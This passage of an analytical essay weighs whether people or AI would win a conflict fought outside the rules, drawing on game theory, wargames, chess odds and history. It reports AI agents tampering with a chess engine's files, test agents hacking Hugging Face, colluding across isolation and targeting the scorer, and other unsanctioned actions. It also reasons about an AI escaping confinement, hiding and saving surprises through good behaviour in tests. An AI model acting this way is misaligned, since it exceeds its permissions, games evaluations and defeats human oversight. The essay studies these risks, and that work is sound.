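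It is less clear how much the experiment shows about a model's inclinations. The researchers told the models to win, gave them a task that was almost impossible to complete honestly, and didn't say that interfering with the files was forbidden. An instruction to win a chess match presumably means to win by playing chess, but a model might have treated the set-up as a hacking puzzle. This distinction matters less to the question of whether people keep an advantage outside the rules, because an AI in a real conflict may be under orders to win by any means.

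The engine was also an easy opponent to cheat, because it couldn't notice tampering, call an arbiter or ask for a new game. A human who found the pieces in impossible places would refuse to accept the result. The 6% measures how often a model succeeded against an unguarded file system, which is much easier than defeating a person.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, had no part in the test. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried it out.

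METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August, on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

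The agents changed the game by going outside the test and, without being asked, drawing in a company that hadn't agreed to take part. They also targeted the test's scoring.

The apparent motive is an inference and is open to doubt. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes an AI-refereed exercise that used the incident as its scenario and required investigators to establish what the agents had intended. The exercise was played under three standards of proof: the agents' written reasoning, their behaviour alone, and written reasoning backed by a second source. In one event, the investigators admitted a weakness in their own position, which was that written reasoning may not show why an AI acted. Although the exercise is fictional, the difficulty is real, because an agent's notes can leave out what influenced it, and what 700 agents did together may not have a single explanation.

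The attack is mixed evidence about whether open conflict favors people or AI. The agents got into a real company's systems and communicated on a large scale despite measures meant to keep them apart, and OpenAI took about a week to work out that the agents were responsible. But Hugging Face wasn't expecting an attack from a safety test, and the agents don't seem to have been trying to keep what they had gained. Once OpenAI knew, it moved to contain them, and it later paused some of its training. Nobody has shown how such agents would do against defenders who expected them, or whether they could have kept going after people responded.

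### How often agents overstep, and when people say no

The Hugging Face attack is a single incident, so it doesn't show how often agents behave this way. In 122 runs from August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of the runs (about 8%). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 14%, assuming the runs were independent.

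The tasks and definitions differ too much to compare this rate with the 37% for o1-preview and conclude that agents have become better behaved. The chess test counted attempts to interfere with a match the model was losing, whereas an unsanctioned action can be anything an agent had no permission to do. Such rates also depend heavily on how hard the task is to do honestly, because an agent that can do the job properly has less reason to look for another way.

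One of the AISI cases is more informative than the overall rate because it involved someone who could refuse. An agent offered code to a software project's maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, and the maintainer turned it down. The code needed the maintainer's consent, however clever the idea behind it was.

A single refusal doesn't show that maintainers are a reliable defence. People do accept bad code, and an agent could resubmit the code under another name or send something more convincing to a more tired maintainer. But the earlier tests left out obstacles like a maintainer's refusal. The chess engine could not object, and hide-and-seek had no one outside the two teams whose permission an agent might need.

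A test of whether an AI can beat people outside the rules would therefore have to record more than whether it found a loophole. It should also measure how often the loophole worked, whether people noticed, and whether the AI was still ahead after they responded. Most published results cover only the first two. Eurisko is one of the few cases with a full sequence of moves and responses, and the response that finally stopped it was available to a tournament organiser but not to a program that designed fleets.

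These loopholes were also easy to check. Eurisko could test a fleet in simulated battles, and an agent attacking a computer system usually learns quickly whether it has got in. So these loopholes are weak evidence about inventions that nobody can test in advance, such as a plan to split an alliance.

### Invention in free-play wargames

Free-play wargames come closest to testing invention of that kind, because they have no fixed list of moves. In Hogan and Brennen's system, each player receives the story so far and is asked what it does next. An umpire, also a language model, combines the players' plans into an account of what happened. Hogan and Brennen tell it to include unexpected consequences, so the account can include riots or accidents that no player ordered.

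In one game, the leaders of two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, dispute a province. Hogan and Brennen told each leader either to avoid war at all costs (the "dove" persona) or to pursue national aims even if this required war (the "hawk" persona). They ran each combination of personas 20 times, and each move covered a year.

| Azuristan | Crimsonia | Runs with armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
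| Dove | Dove | 1 of 20 |
| Dove | Hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Hawk | Hawk | 14 of 20 |

The difference between 4 and 14 is too large to be chance, though the difference between 1 and 4 could easily be. So the models' instructions clearly influenced the outcome, but we can learn very little about invention from this. A player told that war is acceptable went to war more often, and Hogan and Brennen didn't measure whether either leader thought of something a diplomat would have missed. Their 2024 system could run on a model small enough for a gaming laptop.

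Hogan and Brennen's umpire also sometimes credited players with plans they had never proposed. The two argue that language models can play open-ended games only because they tend to make things up, since proposing a plan and imagining its outcome both require invention. That seems partly right, but inventing a plan is a different skill from inventing evidence that it worked, and only the first would help in a war.

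### Comparisons with human experts

Max Lamparth and colleagues made the most direct comparison with people in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They had 214 national security experts play a fictional US-China crisis in teams, and had language models simulate the teams in the same crisis. The models broadly agreed with the experts on the direction of policy but differed on individual actions and were sometimes more aggressive. Changing the simulated players' backgrounds made surprisingly little difference, in contrast to what Hogan and Brennen found with their doves and hawks.

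Human and simulated teams never faced each other, so the comparison shows how closely the models resemble experts but not how well they would do against them. Both the experts and the models chose from a prewritten menu of 21 yes-or-no decisions, so neither could get credit for an option the designers hadn't thought of.

More recent models produced more dramatic results. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three frontier models play simulated nuclear crises against each other. Before acting, each model had to reflect on the situation and forecast what its opponent would do. Panda and Reddie (2026) report in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%.

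Panda and Reddie, who both study nuclear crises through wargames, warn against reading Payne's results as a forecast of nuclear war. They see wargames as a way to study how people judge and decide under pressure, so a game with only language models as players produces data about language models. That is a good objection to using the results to predict what a human president would do, but it has less force here because the question is what AI players do.

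Their explanation of the results is more damaging to the idea of an inventive AI. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing about how to end a limited nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing them, and they tend to keep their doubts private. If models escalate because they have absorbed this literature, they are repeating familiar ideas, and an opponent who had read the same books might find them fairly predictable.

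Panda and Reddie admit that nobody can be sure why the models behaved as they did. Human experts learned from the same books as the models, so the models may be no more conventional than the people they would replace. But a high rate of nuclear use is not a sign of inventiveness, since every player already knows the weapons exist.

### How much the umpire decides

A free-play wargame can't show whether a truly new idea would work in a real conflict, because the umpire decides whether it works in the game. Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming specialist whom Epstein cites, calls the umpire the dominant player because the umpire decides the results of moves and so controls the reality the other players see.

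In a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Epstein measured how much this matters when the umpire is an AI. He took 378 player actions from nine games of the Hugging Face exercise. Each action came with a claim about its chance of success, and an umpire turned the claim into a target for a 20-sided die. Under rigid rules, for example, an action with a 60% chance might succeed on a roll of 9 or more. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed, so an outcome could change only if the umpire set a different target.

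He then had the same AI judge the same actions twice. When the judge started from the rulebook's target and could adjust it, between 3% and 6% of outcomes changed on the second run. When it set the target freely, between 14% and 16% changed. This freedom made more difference than the choice of AI. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro added only about 3 percentage points to the share of outcomes that changed, and with nine games even that could be noise.

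If two rulings set targets k faces apart on a 20-sided die, they disagree on k of the 20 possible rolls, so the outcome changes with probability k/20. A rate of 15% therefore corresponds to an average shift of about three faces. That shift is modest for any one action, but a campaign involves many. If the changes are independent, the chance that at least one of ten outcomes changes on a second run is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%.

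A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the 378 rulebook outcomes, but the number of successful actions moved by only 8 because the changes nearly cancelled out. Totals can hide important changes, since which actions succeed can matter more than how many do. One of the exercise's published findings rested on only 15 rulings, and every second run changed how often that finding appeared.

Epstein himself says that none of this shows which umpire was right. Following a rulebook could produce the same wrong answer every time. A rulebook may even be worse for testing inventiveness, because it covers the actions its writers had in mind, while an umpire with more freedom can at least consider a new one. But the result then depends more on the umpire's mood, or on the equivalent in a machine.

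An AI umpire may also favour AI players. Epstein cites research in which AI judges preferred text they recognised as their own, and other work that found a bias towards longer answers. His own test avoided the first problem by using scripted players. But if a language model writes three polished pages and a colonel writes four lines, an AI umpire might well prefer the model's plan for reasons that would not matter in real conflict.

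The strongest result against people who could respond comes from Diplomacy, a game whose fixed list of orders leaves nothing for an umpire to judge. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games, scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Its opponents could form alliances against it, break their promises and change their plans mid-game. But they played anonymously and weren't told that one player was a machine, so they had no reason to look for a machine's weaknesses or to unite against one.

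## What a new option is worth, and to whom

Most of Cicero's opponents presumably never considered that one player might be a machine. Ordinary game theory can't describe a gap like that. Its players can be unsure which cards an opponent holds, but it assumes that they can all list every possibility. A player who is unaware of an option can't give it even a small probability.

In 1972 the economist G. L. S. Shackle complained that game theory left out surprise, which he thought was the most powerful element in war, and any change in what had seemed to be the rules (recounted in Schipper 2021, *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*). Game theorists have since built models that include surprise, and these help to work out what a new option is worth and who benefits from it.

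### A move that one player hasn't thought of

*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) gives a small example with two players, A and B. A moves first and can go down, which ends the game, or across, which lets B choose between down and across.

| A's move | B's move | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | None | 1 | 1 |
| Across | Down | 2 | 3 |
| Across | Across | 0 | 2 |

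If B gets to move, B does best by going down. If A knows this, A goes across and gets 2. Suppose instead that A has never thought of B's down move. As far as A can see, going across leads to 0, so A goes down and both players get 1. A's unawareness leaves A one point worse off and B two points worse off, even though B knows the move.

B would therefore gain by telling A about it. That would be foolish in a war, where B's secret move would usually hurt A. Halpern and Rêgo mention the example of military technology that the enemy doesn't know exists. But many conflicts leave room for a deal that both sides prefer to fighting, and an option that only one side has thought of can't be part of a deal until that side reveals it.

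Beliefs about the other side's awareness matter too. Suppose A knows about the move but thinks there is a probability p that B doesn't. Going across is then worth 2(1 − p) to A, which is more than the 1 A gets from going down only if p is below 1/2. If A thinks B has probably missed the move, A goes down and both get 1, even if both in fact know every move.

Halpern and Rêgo handle such cases by using several games at once, one for what is really possible and one for each version a player might believe in. In their equilibrium, each player makes the best choice in the version they believe in. Players' awareness can also change during play. For example, an investor who uses an unusual strategy may give other investors the idea.

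### Knowing that something may be missing

People often suspect they have missed something without knowing what it is. In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a family doctor who sends a patient to a cancer specialist. The doctor knows that the specialist is aware of useful treatments that he himself isn't aware of, but he can't name one, because he would have to be aware of it to name it.

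Halpern and Rêgo model this awareness of unawareness by adding a "virtual move" to the player's version of the game. It stands for something the opponent might do, and the player roughly guesses how the game would turn out after it. Halpern's *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) compares this to how a chess program searches a certain number of moves ahead and then estimates how good the position is.

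A virtual move makes it possible to hedge. Suppose a general can advance or hold. Advancing is worth 10 if the enemy has no unknown weapon and −20 if it has one, while holding is worth 4 either way. If q is the probability of an unknown weapon, advancing is better when 10(1 − q) − 20q > 4, or when q is below 20%. The general doesn't have to know what the weapon is. She can also wait until she knows more, keep troops in reserve, or consult someone who might know, as the doctor does. Halpern adds that a side with such a suspicion may be more willing to make peace.

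Estimating q is hard. Against a familiar enemy, the general can count how often it has surprised her before, but nobody has such a record for a conflict with an AI more capable than people. The general also loses out if she is too cautious. If q is really 2%, advancing is worth 9.4, and she gives up more than half of that by holding because she fears a secret weapon. So a side known for surprises can benefit from that reputation even when it has no surprises left.

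### Two sides in two different games

In 1977 the British researcher Peter Bennett proposed a simpler way to describe such conflicts, called a hypergame, in which each side has its own complete game and the games may differ. According to *Hypergame Theory* (Kovach, Gibson and Lamont, 2015), a player may be wrong about what the others want, which actions they have, who is taking part, or several of these at once. A move that makes sense in one player's game can then look irrational to an opponent.

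*A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player doesn't know that scissors exists. That player thinks paper can never lose, so the sensible choice is to play it every time. The other player answers with scissors and wins every time. In the ordinary game, neither player can expect to come out ahead.

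Trencsenyi and colleagues compare this to the fall of France in 1940, which Bennett and Malcolm Dando analysed as a hypergame in 1979. In the game as France saw it, Germany could attack the fortified Maginot Line or come through Belgium in the north. France could hold the line or move its best troops north, and its plan dealt well with both attacks. Germany saw a third option, which was to attack between the other two routes, through the hills and forests of the Ardennes. On 10 May the Germans attacked and the French moved north. Three days later German troops crossed the river Meuse at Sedan, behind the Ardennes, and within another week they reached the Channel and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.

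Germany defeated France in 1940 with fewer divisions than the Allies had. AFPAAA's *The Fall of France* counts 135 German divisions on the Western Front against 151 Allied ones, and says the French gave the approaches from the Ardennes the lowest priority because they thought the forest "impenetrable". *Hypergames 101* notes that a strategy can be stable given the options a player sees but unstable in the full game, which fits the French plan.

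But unlike the player in the example, who doesn't know about scissors, the French commanders had thought of an attack through the Ardennes and judged it too unlikely to prepare for properly. In 1938 the French general Gaston Prételat ran a map exercise in which the Germans came through the Ardennes and reached the Meuse in about 60 hours, which is close to what happened. *Ernest May, 'Strange Victory'*, a University of Sydney review of May's history of the campaign, reports his view that the Allies' major error was to misunderstand German intentions.

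This is a general problem with hypergames. Bennett developed them to explain conflicts that were already over, and once the outcome is known, it is easy to say that the loser's version of the game lacked the winning move. But the difference between never thinking of a move and underrating it matters in practice. Better intelligence could have changed French minds about the Ardennes, but it doesn't help with a message that nobody knows how to read.

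### Three routes and one guard

A simple example separates the value of having another option from the value of keeping it secret. An attacker picks one of n routes to a target, and a defender with a single guard picks one to block, each without seeing the other's choice. The attacker succeeds unless both pick the same route. If both know all the routes, the defender's best plan is to guard each with probability 1/n, and the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − 1/n.

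| Routes that both sides know | Routes that only the attacker knows | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1 | Certain, until the defender learns of the third route |

A third route that both sides know about adds 1/6 to the attacker's chance of success, because the attacker needs only one open route while the defender has to worry about all of them. Keeping the route secret adds another 1/3, but only until the defender discovers it.

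The same calculation works for any number of routes. If both sides already know n routes, one more that both know adds 1/(n(n + 1)) to the attacker's chance. Keeping it secret from the defender adds a further 1/(n + 1), so secrecy is worth n times as much as the extra route itself. With ten known routes, an eleventh adds less than one percentage point if the defender knows about it and ten points if the defender doesn't. In a war, where both sides already have many options, most of the value of a new one probably comes from the opponent not having thought of it.

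The example leaves out that real routes differ in difficulty, and a new one is worth nothing if the attacker can't use it. In 1940 the Ardennes was valuable because German tanks could get through it and the French army had moved elsewhere.

### How long a surprise lasts

Using a secret option usually reveals it. Schipper distinguishes learning, in which a player rules out possibilities, from discovery, in which a player adds possibilities she had never considered. In one example, an employer can do a job herself or delegate it to an employee. She knows of two things he might do, and delegating looks better whichever he chooses. But he has a third action she hasn't thought of, which gives him a payoff of 10 and leaves her with nothing. This works only once, because she then knows about the action and does the job herself the next time.

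Schipper argues that the first round can't be an equilibrium in the usual sense of a stable pattern of behaviour, because playing it changes how the employer understands the game. In his model, this process of discovery eventually reaches a game in which the players' actions lead to no further discoveries. Even then, a player may have an action that the others are unaware of, as long as play never reveals it.

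The value of a secret route therefore depends on how quickly the defender notices it. If each use reveals the route with probability d, the attacker can expect to use it 1/d times, including the use that reveals it. With d = 1, the secrecy of the third route is worth an extra 1/3 of a success. With d = 0.2, the secret lasts for five attacks on average and is worth about 1.7 extra successes. Hacking can be more like the second case because a careful intruder may leave few traces, whereas a defender would notice an army coming out of the Ardennes.

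If using a surprise once reveals it, its owner has a reason to save it. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this argument in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979). One of his examples is Britain's control of German spies during the Second World War. British intelligence let the spies send a lot of true information for years to win Germany's trust, then used them to mislead Germany about where the Allies would land in 1944. A long period without surprises is therefore weak evidence that an opponent has none. Good behavior in every test is likewise weak evidence that an AI isn't saving a surprise, although most systems that behave well presumably aren't.

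A side that notices a surprise may also be unable to respond to it. The French learned about the Ardennes attack within days, but much of their mobile reserve had already gone north. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France* describes the French doctrine of the "methodical battle", which relied on careful preparation and tried to avoid improvised encounters. An army trained this way was poorly suited to making a new plan in a few days.

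### Defences that cover several routes

Defenders can invent things too. If a new alarm lets the one guard cover k of the n routes at once, the attacker's chance falls to 1 − k/n. With three routes, an alarm that lets the guard cover two cuts the attacker's chance from 2/3 to 1/3, which is lower than the 1/2 the attacker had before the third route existed.

More generally, suppose the number of known routes grows by a and the number the defender can cover grows by b. The attacker is worse off if b/a is greater than k/n, the share covered at the start. A defender who covers one route in ten needs to cover only one more to make up for ten new ones. So a large and growing number of ways to attack doesn't by itself mean attackers are gaining.

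Some defences work even against routes the defender has never thought of. A guard at the target, where all the routes end, will meet the attacker whichever way it comes. Offline backups protect a company's files from an intruder who deletes them, no matter how the intruder got in. A separate channel for the owners' orders would have protected Claudius's shop from the forged board minutes and from tricks nobody had tried yet. Such defences don't depend on guessing the opponent's plan, so people who expect a more inventive opponent should prefer them.

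An inventive attacker may still get around these defenses by changing the target. Backups don't help if the intruder threatens to publish the files instead of deleting them, which criminal gangs began to do on a large scale around 2019. And a defender who learns one route at a time may find that the attacker has discovered a whole family of routes, as KataGo's developers found with the ring attacks.

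### Each side as the attacker

To compare inventive sides, we need to add two speeds to the illustration. Suppose an attacker discovers new routes at random, at an average rate of r per month, and the defender takes T months on average to learn of each one and block it. By a standard result from queueing theory, the attacker then has rT secret routes on average at any moment, and the chance that it has none is e^(−rT). If it has at least one, it is certain to succeed. Otherwise it has to choose among the n known routes, and its chance of success is 1 − 1/n. Its overall chance is therefore 1 − e^(−rT)/n.

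The next table uses two known routes and made-up speeds, and lets each side attack in turn.

| Attacker | Routes it discovers per month | Time the defender takes to learn of one | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2 | One month | 93% |
| People | 0.5 | One week | 56% |
| AI | 2 | Three days | 59% |

Without secret routes, every figure would be 50%, so invention helps whoever is attacking, human or machine. The AI does much better attacking in the first row than people do in the second, because it discovers routes faster and its opponents learn more slowly. In the last row, people learn ten times faster than before, and the AI loses most of its advantage, although it still discovers four times as many routes as they do.

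The reply assumes that a more capable agent finds more useful actions, and finds them sooner. In this example, inventiveness alone doesn't give it a large lead, because only the product of r and T matters. People could compensate for being less inventive by watching more closely, sharing what they learn and reacting faster. But a more capable agent would probably also understand its opponents' actions sooner and hide its own methods better. The incidents so far suggest that human reaction times vary a lot. OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, while the colleague who recognised the illegal onion contract did so just from reading about it.

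It isn't obvious which side would be the attacker in a conflict between people and an AI. An AI trying to get out of a secured computer needs only one way out, while the people guarding the computer have to block every one. Once out, the AI may have to stay hidden for months while it gathers money and equipment, and its pursuers then need only one clue to find it. The security specialist Richard Bejtlich calls this the intruder's dilemma, because an intruder has to take many steps inside a network and any of them can reveal it. Kraus's list of chances to stop the fictional AI Sable relies on the same idea.

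One success may also not be enough for an attacker. In 1984 the IRA tried to kill Margaret Thatcher with a bomb in a Brighton hotel, and afterwards told the British government that "we only have to be lucky once". Plenty of its other attacks succeeded over three decades, but it never forced Britain out of Northern Ireland. The route example exaggerates the attacker's advantage in any conflict where the defender can lose something important and carry on.

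### Why losers change the game

The side that is losing usually has the most to gain from a new option. The political scientist William Riker built a theory of politics around this in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) and *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986). He argued that politicians who keep losing on the existing issues raise new ones to split the winning majority, while the winners would rather keep things as they are.

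A made-up vote among three council members shows how this works. Ann wants a tax rate of 1%, Bob wants 2% and Carl wants 3%. Bob's 2% beats any other rate, because either Ann or Carl will always side with him against it. Then Ann brings up a road that Bob would like built and that she and Carl don't want. She proposes a tax of 1.8% and a short stretch of the road. Ann prefers this to a 2% tax with no road, because the lower tax matters more to her than a short road, and Bob is happy to give up a little on tax to get the road. The package passes by two votes to one. But Carl can now use the road to undo Ann's win, by offering Bob a slightly longer stretch with a tax of 2.2%.

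Riker's favourite real case is Abraham Lincoln's question to Stephen Douglas in a debate at Freeport, Illinois, in 1858. Lincoln asked whether settlers could keep slavery out of a territory before it became a state. Answering no would have hurt Douglas in Illinois. He said yes, which angered the South. Douglas kept his Senate seat, but the Democratic Party split over slavery in 1860 and Lincoln won the presidency. Critics think Riker overstated the importance of such manoeuvres. Douglas had given much the same answer before the debate. Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's historical cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that they don't support his claims.

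Losers also have a simpler reason to change the game, which doesn't depend on voting. Suppose one side expects to lose by 10 points, with a standard deviation of 5. If the results follow a normal distribution, it wins about 2% of the time. A change that doubles the standard deviation to 10 without moving the average raises this to about 16%. So a change that makes the outcome less predictable can help the weaker side and hurt the stronger one, even if it leaves the expected margin the same.

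This supports the optimists' premise that people leave a game when they are losing it, as the organisers of the Traveller tournament did when Eurisko beat their human entrants. But an AI has the same incentive, as o1-preview's tampering in nearly hopeless chess matches suggests. People currently own the buildings and power stations, write the laws and command the armies, so an AI that wanted to take control from them would start out weaker and have more reason to change the game. People would have that reason only once they had started to lose, and by then they might have fewer ways to change it.

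Winners also sometimes change the game to stay ahead. A governing party may redraw electoral districts, and a large company may buy a rival before it becomes dangerous. People could likewise use their present lead to close off options that an AI might need later.

### Wars between strong and weak

Past wars offer one rough test of whether weaker sides do better when they refuse to fight on the stronger side's terms. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined about 200 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was roughly ten times as strong as the other in population and armed forces. The stronger side won about 71% of them.

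He then sorted each side's strategy into two types. In a direct approach, a side tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces. In an indirect approach, it tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The weak side does this through guerrilla warfare, and the strong side through brutality against civilians.

| Approaches of the two sides | Strong side won | Weak side won |
|---|---|---|
| Matching (both direct or both indirect) | 76% | 24% |
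| Opposed (one direct, one indirect) | 37% | 63% |

His explanation is that opposed approaches keep the strong side from using its strength. Guerrillas avoid the battles they would lose, the war drags on, and the strong side, which usually has less at stake, gets tired of it.

The figures are less solid than they look. The overall result implies that only about 25 wars, or one in eight, fell into the opposed category. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 80%, which is still well above 24%. Arreguín-Toft also had to assign each side one main strategy per war, but armies often change strategy partway through. Weak sides also didn't choose guerrilla warfare at random, and those that chose it may have had mountains to hide in or a friendly country across the border.

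Other scholars emphasize different causes. Jeffrey Record, in *Beating Goliath* (2007), stresses foreign help, without which few insurgents have won. Patricia Sullivan, in *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007), argues that strong states usually succeed when they can take their objective by force, and fail more often when they need the other side to cooperate. The strong side's share of victories also fell from almost nine in ten in the early 19th century to around half after 1950, so part of the effect may come from the period in which opposed wars were more common.

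Guerrilla warfare is ancient, and the strong armies that lost to it knew what it was, so even if Arreguín-Toft is right, his result isn't about unawareness. Guerrilla warfare was valuable because it was hard to counter, which makes it more like a third route that both sides know about. The weak side also typically won because the strong side withdrew. Neither people nor an AI could withdraw from a fight for survival, so waiting for the other side to lose interest might not work for either.

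### Options that hurt their owner

An extra option never harms the side that has it when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss and both sides know all the options. The best result a player can guarantee is max over a of min over b of u(a, b), where a is the player's action, b is the opponent's and u is what the player gets. Adding another action a can't lower this maximum, because the player can always ignore it.

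Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that this stops being true once the two sides have some interests in common, such as avoiding a ruinous fight. Suppose an army holds an island with a bridge behind it, and an enemy is deciding whether to attack. If the enemy stays away, the army gets 2 and the enemy 0. If the enemy attacks and the army retreats, the army gets 0 and the enemy 2. If they fight, both get −5. An army that can retreat will do so when attacked, since 0 is better than −5. The enemy knows this and attacks. If the army burns the bridge first, it has to fight if attacked, so the enemy stays away and the army gets 2 instead of the 0 it gets when it can retreat.

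Claudius had a similar problem, because its power to set any price gave customers a reason to spend hours talking it into charging nothing. A vending machine with fixed prices has fewer options, so customers can't talk it into giving anything away. People who guard an AI system might be safer for the same reason if none of them could let it out alone, because then nobody could gain much by threatening or bribing one of them.

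Burning the bridge works only if the enemy believes there is no other way off the island. A side known for inventiveness will find it harder to convince the enemy of this, because the enemy may suspect it has hidden a boat. A very capable AI could have the same problem whenever it wanted to make a binding threat or promise, since people would struggle to rule out that it had kept a way to back out. It might solve this by letting them inspect its code, but they would have to understand the code well enough to verify the commitment.

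## Numbers: many people against many copies

The route example set one attacker against one defender. A conflict between an AI and humanity might set one AI against eight billion people, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks that would settle it, however inventive the AI was. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he grants the AI a mind 100 times smarter than a person's at every kind of problem people work on. Then he takes other things away from it:

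- In chess, it has only its king and pawns. Hoel, who isn't a practised player, says he would trade piece for piece and win easily.
- In StarCraft, it starts 30 seconds late. He expects great human players to beat it consistently, because it may think 100 times faster but its game doesn't run any faster.
- In another StarCraft game, it starts with a single drone, a basic worker unit, while its opponent's bases cover the whole map.

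He uses the drone to represent a lone AI against humanity. He adds that as contests become more complex and chaotic, intelligence tends to matter less, and numbers, positions and resources matter more.

Hoel is clearly right about the king and pawns, but that example only shows that some handicaps are too big for any amount of skill to overcome. To apply this to a real conflict, we need to know how big a handicap skill can overcome and whether the AI would be outnumbered by more than that. The 30-second delay is the only small handicap among his examples, and he offers it as a guess.

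### How much material skill can overcome

Chess is useful for studying how far extra resources can make up for less skill, because strong players have long given weaker ones "odds" by removing some of their own pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal reports playing the engine Stockfish 14 this way. With an estimated rating of 1100 against Stockfish's 3549, titotal had less than one chance in a million of winning an even game. Stockfish lost nine games out of ten when it played without its queen, and won about half when it played without two bishops. When it gave up a rook, titotal needed around 50 games to win one.

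titotal's method was to avoid blunders and trade pieces whenever possible. By the usual count (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), each side starts with 39 points, so Stockfish without its queen has 30. If both sides then lose all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, and the human's lead has grown from 30% to 50%. Fewer pieces also leave the engine fewer ways to set traps.

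This looks like good news for Hoel, but Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It picks its moves on the assumption that the other side will reply well. That is a poor assumption when good replies would beat it anyway and its only hope is that the opponent makes mistakes. Leela Chess Zero, a free engine that volunteers built on AlphaZero's method, now has versions trained for odds games against programs that imitate human players. These versions set problems that people tend to get wrong. The results against strong players have been startling:

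| Leela plays without | Opponent | Time for each human player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | 14–2 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A queen | Hikaru Nakamura | Bullet (even faster than blitz) | Drawn match |
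| A queen, while the opponent lacks a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |

Nakamura is one of the best fast players in the world. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that he also lost a blitz match at rook odds, by 9.5 to 4.5, and was surprised that the bigger handicap hadn't helped him more. The slow games, from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), are the strictest test, because the organisers paid for wins and draws and could rule out cheating. One home computer played up to 12 games at once. Xiong's result comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), which describes a prize for the first strong player to come out ahead. Grandmasters and other titled players played more than 400 games at that speed, and only Xiong came out ahead.

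Part of this progress came from making the engine take its opponent into account. Earlier odds versions played worse if they searched too far, because they abandoned traps after finding refutations that a human would probably have missed. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a search method that avoids this. At queen odds, it raised the win rate from 35% to 58% with about the same computation.

The exchange rate depends on how well the stronger side understands the weaker side's mistakes. titotal's win rate at queen odds was specific to Stockfish. By December 2025, a person had to be nearly as strong as an international master, the rank below grandmaster, to break even in blitz against the version of Leela trained for those odds. A general AI agent that had read most of what people have written about their own errors might also understand them well, though nobody has measured this in anything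 like a war.

Leela still loses if its handicap is large enough. In the discussion under *some data from leelapieceodds*, a forum post with graphs of Leela's results, someone who had played about 15 normal games of chess describes beating it within ten games when it played without its bishops and knights. People also do better with more time. At rook odds, Leela performed about 600 rating points better against people playing fast than against people with 90 minutes to think. People who notice a threat early and can take their time are therefore in a much better position than people who have to respond in minutes.

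Chess also casts doubt on Hoel's claim that complexity makes intelligence less important. Leela wins by keeping the board crowded and complicated, while people win by trading pieces. The games don't refute Hoel, because he is thinking of chaos that nobody can compute, and chess has none. But they suggest that the side with more material and less skill should want a simpler contest. If people outnumber the AI but the AI is more inventive, an open action space may favor the AI.

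None of this shows how large an advantage in numbers would offset greater intelligence in a real conflict, as titotal acknowledges. Secret information, new technology and betrayal all seem to favour the more intelligent side. Unlike a chess player, a side in a real conflict can also persuade its enemies to change sides, as Cortés did with the Tlaxcalans. But a rogue AI that people caught early might face all the world's armies while it still depended on people for electricity. One of titotal's readers replies that such an AI wouldn't reveal itself when it was weakest.

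### Why the AIs need not be few

Hoel's drone stands for a single agent, but software is easy to copy. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no smarter than people could still defeat humanity by coming to rival it in numbers.

Karnofsky bases his estimate on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. He assumes that the first AI able to do nearly any remote job takes 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The same amount of computation used for training could run it for 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year, a number equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. He treats this as a starting point because the copies could earn money to rent more computers.

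Both inputs are guesses, and the number of copies depends directly on them. If the model needed ten times as much computation to run, there would be 30 million copies. His training figure is also much larger than any company is known to have used.

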